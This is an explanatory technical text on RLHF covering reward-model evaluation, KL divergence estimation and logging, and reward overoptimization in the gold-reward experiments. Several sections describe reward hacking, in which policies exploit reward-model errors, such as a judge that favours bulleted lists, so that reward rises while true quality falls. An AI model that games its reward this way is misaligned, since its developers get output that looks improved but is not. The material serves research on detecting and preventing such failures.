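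In September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on answers from these nine policies and three unmodified models. Bradley-Terry ratings calculated from the votes ran from 1172 to 1216 for the policies, so the top policy should win about 56% of votes against the bottom one. The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was rated 1178. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below that, well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that preference training helped them. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the test.

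Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure. Accuracy on the checkable answers also helped predict them, especially in mathematics. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the PPE data had almost no correlation with the ratings. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to train policies with lower ratings.

A reward model can rank language models well but judge single answers poorly. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same research, reports that on PPE's hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 language models almost exactly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it predicted only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure among the nine reward models and lower than the 59.8% of a baseline that goes by length. The policy trained with it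 was rated 1173. Errors on single answers can cancel out in an average over thousands of votes, but they do damage in training, where each comparison affects the policy.

The negative result for RewardBench has at least two possible explanations. Developers may have tuned their reward models to a popular benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own. Selection may also have contributed, because all nine reward models had high RewardBench scores. A test that screens out bad candidates can still be useless for ranking the best ones.

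The evidence for PPE also comes from those nine reward models. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena ratings, but with nine data points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of metric and prompt category, so the best combination will look good partly by luck. They trained with DPO, using the reward models only to label answers from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show how well PPE predicts results in PPO, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes.

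### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in a setting where they could measure quality exactly. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward, the stand-in for human judgment, while the other nine served as imperfect proxies. This gave 90 pairings. For each one, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much of the possible gain it achieved:

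share of possible gain = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (gold-trained policy − starting policy)

Each term is an average gold reward. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy trained on the gold reward averages 3.0, and the policy trained on the proxy averages 2.2, then training on the proxy achieves 60% of the gain from training on the gold reward.

Accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 in best-of-n sampling and 0.64 in PPO, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation (the squared correlations). Proxy reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different gains. Expected calibration error was almost unrelated to the gain in PPO. The ten reward models all started from the same language model and differed mainly in their label noise. Reward models from different developers differ in many more ways, so accuracy may predict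 their gains even less well.

Accuracy would be all a developer needed in the simple case from Gao and colleagues, where the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Wen and colleagues derive the link between accuracy and real gain in this case as an integral, which simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ_noise / σ_quality) / π

Here σ is the standard deviation, and the arctangent is in radians. If noise and quality have the same standard deviation, accuracy is 75%, and half of the apparent gain is real. If the noise has half the standard deviation of quality, accuracy is 85%, and 80% of the gain is real. Some of the researchers' reward models fell well away from this curve. At similar proxy accuracy, stronger optimization did almost no harm with one gold reward, but with another, nearly every proxy eventually lowered true quality. Besides random errors, real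 reward models make systematic ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Two judges with the same scores

The same problem appears in newer reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies were almost identical on pairs from three benchmarks, at 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences), 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 (excluding Ties), and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes.

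The researchers then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving on outside tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each preference and checked whether the judge had relied on the same considerations. In one illustration, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but the reason it gives is that the reply has a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 40%. A policy trained with a judge that rewards bulleted lists can get higher rewards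 by adding lists, without becoming more sympathetic.

Training a judge to choose correctly didn't fix its reasons. Training Qwen3-8B as a judge on labels alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse, averaging 57.6 instead of the 58.1 reached with the original judge. Rewarding the judge only when both its choice and its reasons were right produced about the same accuracy, 89.8%, but raised the policy's average to 59.7.

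The paper also proposes a stricter score, the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reasons are right. Its correlation with policy performance was 0.92 or higher on all three benchmarks, compared with 0.38 or lower for ordinary accuracy. Much of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six other judges with tabulated results, the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and between 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but this comparison includes only six judges, and three of them are versions of one small model. The method also assumes that one explanation is the right one, though Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several valid reasons to prefer the same answer.

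### Pairs from other models

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can differ from its results in training partly because benchmark pairs usually come from language models other than the policy. A reward model may be good at telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's but poor at choosing between two answers from the same model.

The evidence for testing only on answers from the policy is mixed. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with ones from the model they were about to train, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain rose from 0.61 to 0.65 in PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 in best-of-n sampling. However, their reward models and policy all started from the same language model, so they could not have observed the kind of mismatch that hurt PPO with the Llama-based reward models. They also collected the policy's answers before training, when they are most like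 ordinary test data.

Reward models also slightly favor answers from language models of their own lineage. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tülu. This bias might help explain why a reward model trains a policy from another lineage badly, though the researchers didn't test this.

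### When the scores are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a language model poorly, because training depends on the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these differences with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

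Multiplying every score by ten multiplies reward variance by 100, so reward variance can be compared between reward models only when their scores are on a common scale. Suppose developers have rescaled three reward models so that their scores over a broad set of answers run from 0 to 1. The policy currently responds to a prompt with one of three answers, each equally likely. The answers' true quality is 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) and 1 (good).

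| Reward model | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0.116 |

A ranks everything correctly but gives these answers nearly the same score. It uses the rest of its scale for answers that this policy rarely gives. B ranks the poor answer above the fair one but scores the good one far higher than both.

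In the simplest form of policy training, each update changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

Under A, the good answer's logit rises by about 0.003 times the learning rate (⅓ × 0.01). Under B, it rises by about 0.16 times the learning rate (⅓ × 0.47). When the other two answers are included, the policy's true quality initially improves 30 times as fast under B, despite B's mistake.

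Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

B's variance is about 1,700 times A's, so the minimum time under A is about 12 times as long, other things being equal. This holds for true quality as well as for the proxy reward. The researchers also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. That proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and both proofs assume exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples. The researchers report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some, training with a higher-variance proxy produced a better policy than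 training with the true reward.

Longer training would not fully solve the problem with A if there is a KL penalty. Malik and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05. At that value, the formula for the optimal policy from Rafailov and colleagues gives the good answer a probability of only 40% under A, up from 33% at the start, and makes it almost certain under B. Developers could spread A's scores further apart separately for each prompt, but that would magnify its random errors along with its real distinctions.

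Reward variance also depends on the policy. If another language model often gave answers that A scores at 0.1 and 0.9, A would be very effective for training it. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ between starting policies, so no single leaderboard can be right for every developer.

### Errors that matter more than others

Reward model C in the table has the same accuracy and reward variance as B, and at first it improves the policy's true quality at the same rate. But C scores the fair answer above the good one, so without a KL penalty, training would continue until the policy gave only the fair answer, whose quality is 0.5. The policy's average quality was also 0.5 at the start, so all the early improvement would be lost. Accuracy counts this mistake the same as B's, even though B's does no harm in the end.

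Experiments support the idea that a reward model's errors on the best answers matter most in PPO. Wen and colleagues ranked answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of top and middling answers best predicted PPO results. For best-of-n sampling, which changes the answers less, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers. Ordinary test sets mix all kinds of pairs, including many with answers that a policy will soon stop producing.

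A reward model's weakness in one subject can also undo its strength in others. Frick and colleagues compared several ways of combining a reward model's scores across prompt categories. A score near the reward model's worst category predicted the Arena ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers nine reward models, but it is a good reason to look at accuracy by category before relying on the average.

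### What to test before training

Practitioners can use public benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, then test the remaining candidates on the policy they intend to train. At least one candidate should be built on the same starting model as that policy.

The tests can share one set of samples, for example 16 answers from the policy to each of several hundred training prompts. People should label some of the pairs, including pairs among the answers the reward model scores highest, because PPO will make those more common. Several answers per prompt are useful. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, test sets with more answers per prompt generally predicted results better than those with more prompts. The advantage shrank when they accounted for the cost of labeling, and in PPO it mostly disappeared.

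Measuring score spread requires no labels. The practitioner divides each candidate reward model's scores by their standard deviation over the same broad set of answers, then calculates the variance of the scaled scores within each prompt. A candidate with very little spread on most prompts will probably train this policy slowly. A large spread is useful only if the labeled pairs show that the reward model separates good answers from bad ones.

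For prompts with checkable answers, the same samples can be used to plot a best-of-n curve, which shows how often the reward model's top choice is correct as n grows. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Picking at random gives 40% for every n, while a perfect reward model picks a correct answer whenever the sample contains one, which for n = 4 happens 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time. A useful reward model's curve climbs toward the perfect one. If the curve rises and then falls, the larger samples include wrong answers that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues found this pattern for many reward models on coding problems.

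A reward model can do well in best-of-n selection and still fail in PPO, as the Llama-based reward models did after getting the best results in best-of-16. The last test is therefore a short training run with each remaining candidate, using the algorithm, prompts and KL coefficient planned for the full run. The practitioner should compare checkpoints from each run using human raters or tests that don't involve the reward model, because reward curves alone would have made RRM-32B look like a success in the experiment by Lai and colleagues.

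## How is KL divergence from the reference model measured?

Two checkpoints with the same average reward may have drifted very different distances from the reference model. KL divergence measures that drift as an average log-ratio over the policy's answers, which for one prompt x is the sum

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and developers average the result over a set of prompts. KL is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

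KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The formula above, called reverse KL, weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. Forward KL, or KL(π_ref ‖ π), weights each answer by how often the reference model gives it. If training eliminates answers that made up half of the reference model's output and doubles the probability of all the others, reverse KL is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but forward KL is infinite. A policy can therefore lose much of the reference model's variety while reverse KL stays small.

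### From whole answers to tokens

The sum has too many possible answers to compute exactly. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts the vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Even with the smaller vocabulary, there are about 10^511 possible answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead estimate the sum by sampling answers from the policy and averaging their log-ratios, ln(π/π_ref).

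The log-ratio of a single answer is easy to compute. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t ln(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

Developers run both models over the same sampled answer and subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each token. If the policy gave the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the reference model gave them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the token log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.22, and the answer's log-ratio is their sum, 0.92. The training penalty uses the same log-ratios. In the usual implementation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, training subtracts β times the log-ratio from the policy's reward at each token and adds the reward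 model's score at the end of the answer.

Averaging log-ratios over enough samples gives the right KL, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* warns that the estimate is very noisy and can be negative, which true KL never is. One way to reduce the noise is to compute KL exactly at each position, using the probabilities the models output for every token in the vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. This takes much more memory. For a 1,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 130,000, the two models produce 260 million log-probabilities, while the sampled version needs only 2,000. Zhang and Ba compromise by computing the exact terms for a few likely tokens, such as the top 32, and estimating the rest from one extra sampled token.

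### Schulman's three estimators

In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) compares three ways of turning a sample into an estimate. Writing r for π_ref/π, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for whatever the policy sampled, they are:

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

The first estimator, k1, is the plain log-ratio, −ln r, where r is the reference model's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to this. The added term averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the long-run average. Because ln r is never greater than r − 1, k3 is never negative.

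Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is then 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | If the policy samples A (80%) | If the policy samples B (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
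| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL divergence, but k1 is negative whenever the policy samples B. Of the three, k2 is the least noisy, but its average is 11% too low.

The advantage of k3 over k1 is greatest when the two distributions are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. With 1,000 samples, the standard error would be 63% of the true value for k1 and 4.5% for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k1 and k3 were almost equally noisy, and k2 was 25% too high.

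k3 can go badly wrong when calculated on whole answers, because it contains the ratio r itself as well as its logarithm. An answer with a log-ratio of −10 has a k3 of about 22,000, enough to dominate the average of a batch. The problem gets worse for long answers, because whole-answer log-ratios typically grow in proportion to length. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, ran into this problem with diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer at once instead of writing it from left to right. When they trained a model on Sudoku, learning stalled with k3, collapsed with k1 and stayed stable with k2. For ordinary language models, developers can avoid very large ratios by calculating k3 for each token and adding up the results.

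### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Developers who only want to monitor drift need an estimator with the right average value. For training, they also need the right gradient, which determines how each update changes the policy. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimator can have the correct value but the wrong gradient.

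A change to the policy affects KL by changing both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Developers can put a KL estimator in the loss or in the reward, and each placement captures only one of these effects. If they put it in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate directly but treats the sampled answers as fixed. If they put it in the reward, the estimate penalizes each sampled answer, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm makes heavily penalized answers less common.

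For k1, the first effect averages to zero. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Early RLHF work put k1 in the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, put k3 in the loss.

In the two-token case, the correct gradient of KL with respect to A's logit is 0.222, so gradient descent moves the policy back toward equal probabilities. Including k1 in the reward lowers A's reward by 0.470 and raises B's by 0.916, so the policy correctly shifts toward B. Including k3 instead lowers A's reward by 0.095 and B's by 0.584, so the policy produces B even less often and moves further from the reference model.

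With k3 in the loss, the gradient is 0.300. This is the gradient of forward KL, so training still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but with a different trade-off between KL and reward. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.8 multiplied the optimal odds by about 3,000 under reverse KL. Under forward KL, the factor would be only about 16 if these were the only two answers and the reference model gave them equal probabilities. Tang and Munos show that all of this pull comes from the r − 1 term, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. k2 gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is incorrect.

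### Testing the estimators in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how these errors affect real models by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. The table combines their results with the gradients from the two-token case, where the correct gradient is 0.222.

| Setting | Two-token gradient | Unbiased? | Result in training |
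|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 | Yes | Stable, with the best test scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | No | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | No | Stable, with lower test scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. In the stable Qwen runs, results were about the same as with no penalty, as a gradient of zero implies.

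The researchers then compared the two stable settings at β = 0.05. For Qwen, putting k1 in the reward gave relative gains over the other setting of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss captures both effects and gives an unbiased gradient. In the two-token case, the gradients for k3 add up to 0.300 − 0.078, or 0.222. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way, it again did better than with k3 in the loss alone.

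They also tested asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from answers generated by its older versions. None of the four settings gives an unbiased gradient in this case. Even so, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic puzzles was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two settings or with no penalty.

These experiments checked answers with programs rather than a reward model, so they don't show how much the choice of estimator matters in preference training. They also don't fully explain why k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy during training and found differences, but none that accounted for the gap in test scores.

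The choice may matter less when the penalty is very weak or the policy stays close to the reference model. At β = 0.001, Tang and Munos found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached about the same reward for a given KL with k3 in the loss as with the correct token-level gradient. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when both are small. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start, k3 in the loss hardly reduced reverse KL.

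Putting k1 in the reward can also cause problems in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that adding KL to the reward before this step changes the training objective. If every answer to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only by β times KL, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. A penalty that should be tiny then becomes as strong as the usual difference between right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using an algorithm that subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues instead add the KL term after GRPO has normalized the rewards.

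Researchers also disagree about whether to penalize each token for the drift that follows it. An early token affects everything the policy writes afterward, so the exact gradient of whole-answer KL includes the penalties on later tokens, and Yao and colleagues keep them. Zhang and Ba argue that with long reasoning and reliable rewards, it is better to penalize each token only for its own log-ratio. On questions that required a search engine, a method with a whole-answer penalty averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. The two methods differ in other ways, though, so the KL term may not account for the whole gap.

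### Common measurement errors

Many KL figures are not comparable because some are per token and others are per answer. A KL of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats over a 500-token answer. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If answers grow from 200 tokens to 600 while KL per token falls from 0.04 to 0.02, KL per answer rises from 8 nats to 12. Per-token figures also depend on how developers average them. If one answer has 10 nats over 100 tokens and another has 9 nats over 900, averaging the two per-token rates gives 0.055, but dividing total KL by total tokens gives 0.019.

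Sampling settings cause another error because the estimators assume that the policy's answers come from the same distribution as the log-probabilities. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a library function that computes k3, warns that on tokens from any other source the result estimates neither forward nor reverse KL. Developers break this assumption if they sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, and then score the answers with the original probabilities. In the two-token case, a temperature of 0.5 raises A's share of samples from 80% to 94%. The average of k1 then doubles to 0.389, and the average of k3 falls to 0.124.

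With correct sampling, the averages of k1 and k3 over many tokens should agree. If they don't, the samples probably come from a different distribution, or there are too few of them. To measure drift at the temperature users will get, developers need to apply that temperature both when sampling and when calculating the policy's log-probabilities.

Software can create the same mismatch even when the settings agree. Developers often generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. Because of rounding differences, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token from the same weights. An average discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token would look like one nat of drift in a 1,000-token answer. Developers can test for this before training begins, when the policy and the reference model are identical and every log-ratio should be zero.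 Any other value is measurement error. Calculating both models' log-probabilities in the same program removes most of this error. The samples still come from a slightly different distribution, which developers can correct for by weighting each token by its probability under the scored policy divided by its probability under the program that sampled it.

Developers also need to check which model they are measuring KL from. PPO and GRPO compare the current policy with the slightly older version that generated the latest batch of answers, and training software often reports the KL between those two. This figure shows whether an update was too large, but it is a poor measure of total drift from the reference model. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. Fifty equal updates, each 0.0001 nats from the previous version, would add up to about 0.25 nats if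 they all changed the weights in the same direction, but only about 0.005 nats if their directions were unrelated.

The calculation should sum log-ratios only over tokens that the policy generated. It should exclude prompts, padding and search results because they are not sampled from the policy. Both models must also receive the same prompt, including any system instructions.

### What to log

Developers should measure KL on a fixed set of prompts, because otherwise a change between checkpoints may only reflect a change in the prompts. They should sample several answers to each prompt and average the log-ratios within the prompt, then record the mean and an upper percentile, such as the 95th, across prompts. Averaging several answers keeps the upper tail from consisting mostly of prompts with one unusual sample. A mean of 5 nats could come from a policy that has drifted by 5 nats on every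 prompt, or from one that has drifted by 1 nat on 95% of prompts and by 81 nats on the rest. In the second case, developers should read the prompts in the upper tail first.

The log should show reward, answer length and entropy alongside KL. Reward shows what the policy gained by drifting. Length helps to separate greater drift per token from longer answers with the same drift per token. Entropy measures how varied the policy's output is, and it is one part of KL:

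KL = average of −ln π_ref over the policy's answers − entropy of the policy

If KL rises because entropy falls, the policy may just be concentrating on answers that were already likely under the reference model. If the first term rises, the policy is giving answers that were unlikely under the reference model. In the two-token case, the first term is 0.693 whatever the policy does, because the reference model gives both tokens the same probability. The KL of 0.193 nats therefore comes entirely from entropy falling from 0.693 to 0.500.

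None of these figures sets a limit on acceptable drift, which depends on when the answers start getting worse.

### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Some developers train without a KL penalty, which saves memory and lets the policy explore more freely. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the model did best with no penalty. Zhang and Ba, however, needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Both studies used rewards more reliable than a typical reward model's scores. In preference training, removing the penalty makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

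Developers can measure KL without penalizing it. They only need a copy of the starting model, which they can run over saved answers after training. This also lets them compare runs with and without a penalty.

Other developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round reaches the optimum, the factor e^(r/β) in the formula for the optimal policy, where r is now the reward, compounds to e^(kr/β) after k rounds, the same as in a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Four rounds at 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at 0.025. In the paper's experiments, the two approaches gave similar reward-model scores, but resets led to a higher true reward. This equivalence can't explain that difference, so the researchers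 looked for the cause in how the policy changes during training.

After a reset, KL from the latest reference model no longer measures total drift. Suppose two rounds of training each multiply the odds of token A over token B by four, starting from equal probabilities. The policy moves to (0.8, 0.2) and then to about (0.94, 0.06). After the second round, the policy's KL is 0.081 nats from the new reference model but 0.469 nats from the original. Adding the KL of the two rounds gives only 0.274 nats, so developers can't recover the total from the separate figures.

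Zhang and Ba continuously update the reference to a running average of the policy's recent weights. In their search experiments, the best setting averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training steps. KL from such a reference mostly reflects recent changes, so it can fall even as the policy moves further from its starting point. Developers reporting KL should therefore name the model and checkpoint they measured it from, and those who reset or move the reference should also log KL from the original supervised model.

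## When does further training make the model worse?

To find where overoptimization begins, researchers need a trustworthy measure of quality at many levels of drift, and collecting enough human comparisons is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model in place of human raters.

### The gold-reward experiment

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment went as follows:

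1. A supervised fine-tuned policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher.
2. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation.
3. They optimized a policy against each proxy, either with PPO and no KL penalty or by best-of-n sampling.
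4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model, setting the starting policy's average score to zero.

The design leaves out the noise in human labels and any mismatch between those labels and what people want, so real training can fail in more ways.

As optimization continued, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One example from the best-of-n runs is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on a single question are erratic, and at n = 30,000 an answer about potholes brought the gold score back up to 0.55. Averages over many questions were smooth enough for the researchers to fit curves.

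### Two curves and their peaks

The curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The fitted gold rewards are:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly further drift erodes the gain. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

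The table shows values calculated from these formulas with invented coefficients. Its last column gives the KL at which the gold reward returns to its initial value.

| Method | a | b | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
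| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 | 2.7 | 518 |

Reducing b by a fifth moves the best-of-n peak by about two nats and the reinforcement-learning peak by 50 nats. The coefficients are invented, so the table can't show which method is better. The peaks are also broad. On the curve with b at 0.40, the gold reward is within 8% of its maximum between 10 and 40 nats, but more than half of the gain is gone by 100 nats.

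Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small drift.

Neither curve follows from a theory, but the researchers offer an explanation for the decline. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after the policy's answers grow longer than any in that data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes overoptimization to this kind of shift in the policy's answers, and argues that standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited training data.

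### How much KL does best-of-n use?

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated KL from a formula instead of estimating it from samples:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the fraction of the reference model's possible answers that score below a given answer, best-of-n returns that answer n·u^(n−1) times as often as the reference model does, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives the formula, which comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The invented best-of-n peak at 4 nats would correspond to an n of about 147.

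The formula is only an upper bound on the true KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one. At most, best-of-n returns the preferred answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

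The formula's error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n at 16 and no answer likelier than one in 10,000, that is less than 0.05 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers, but it can be much too high when the reference model has only a few likely ones. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference model's probability for the chosen answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound more generally and adds a bound for forward KL, n − 1 − ln n. At n = 16 that is 12.2 nats, so best-of-n looks like a much larger change when measured by forward KL than by reverse KL.

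### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient *a* for every proxy size, while *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

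A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

Weak evidence suggested that proxy reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size and training data. Later work gives less reason to rely on this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that generative reward models that reason before they judge consistently beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use them to train a policy. The collapse under RRM-32B was a similar failure.

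In Gao and colleagues' setting, adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL. It did raise the proxy reward, so it only widened the gap between the two. The penalty made the policy stop drifting earlier, so its effect was like that of stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL is also a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

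A KL threshold is therefore informative only for the method and reward model it was measured with. A limit of 10 nats might be well past the peak for best-of-n and well short of it for PPO, and a new reward model would change both peaks.

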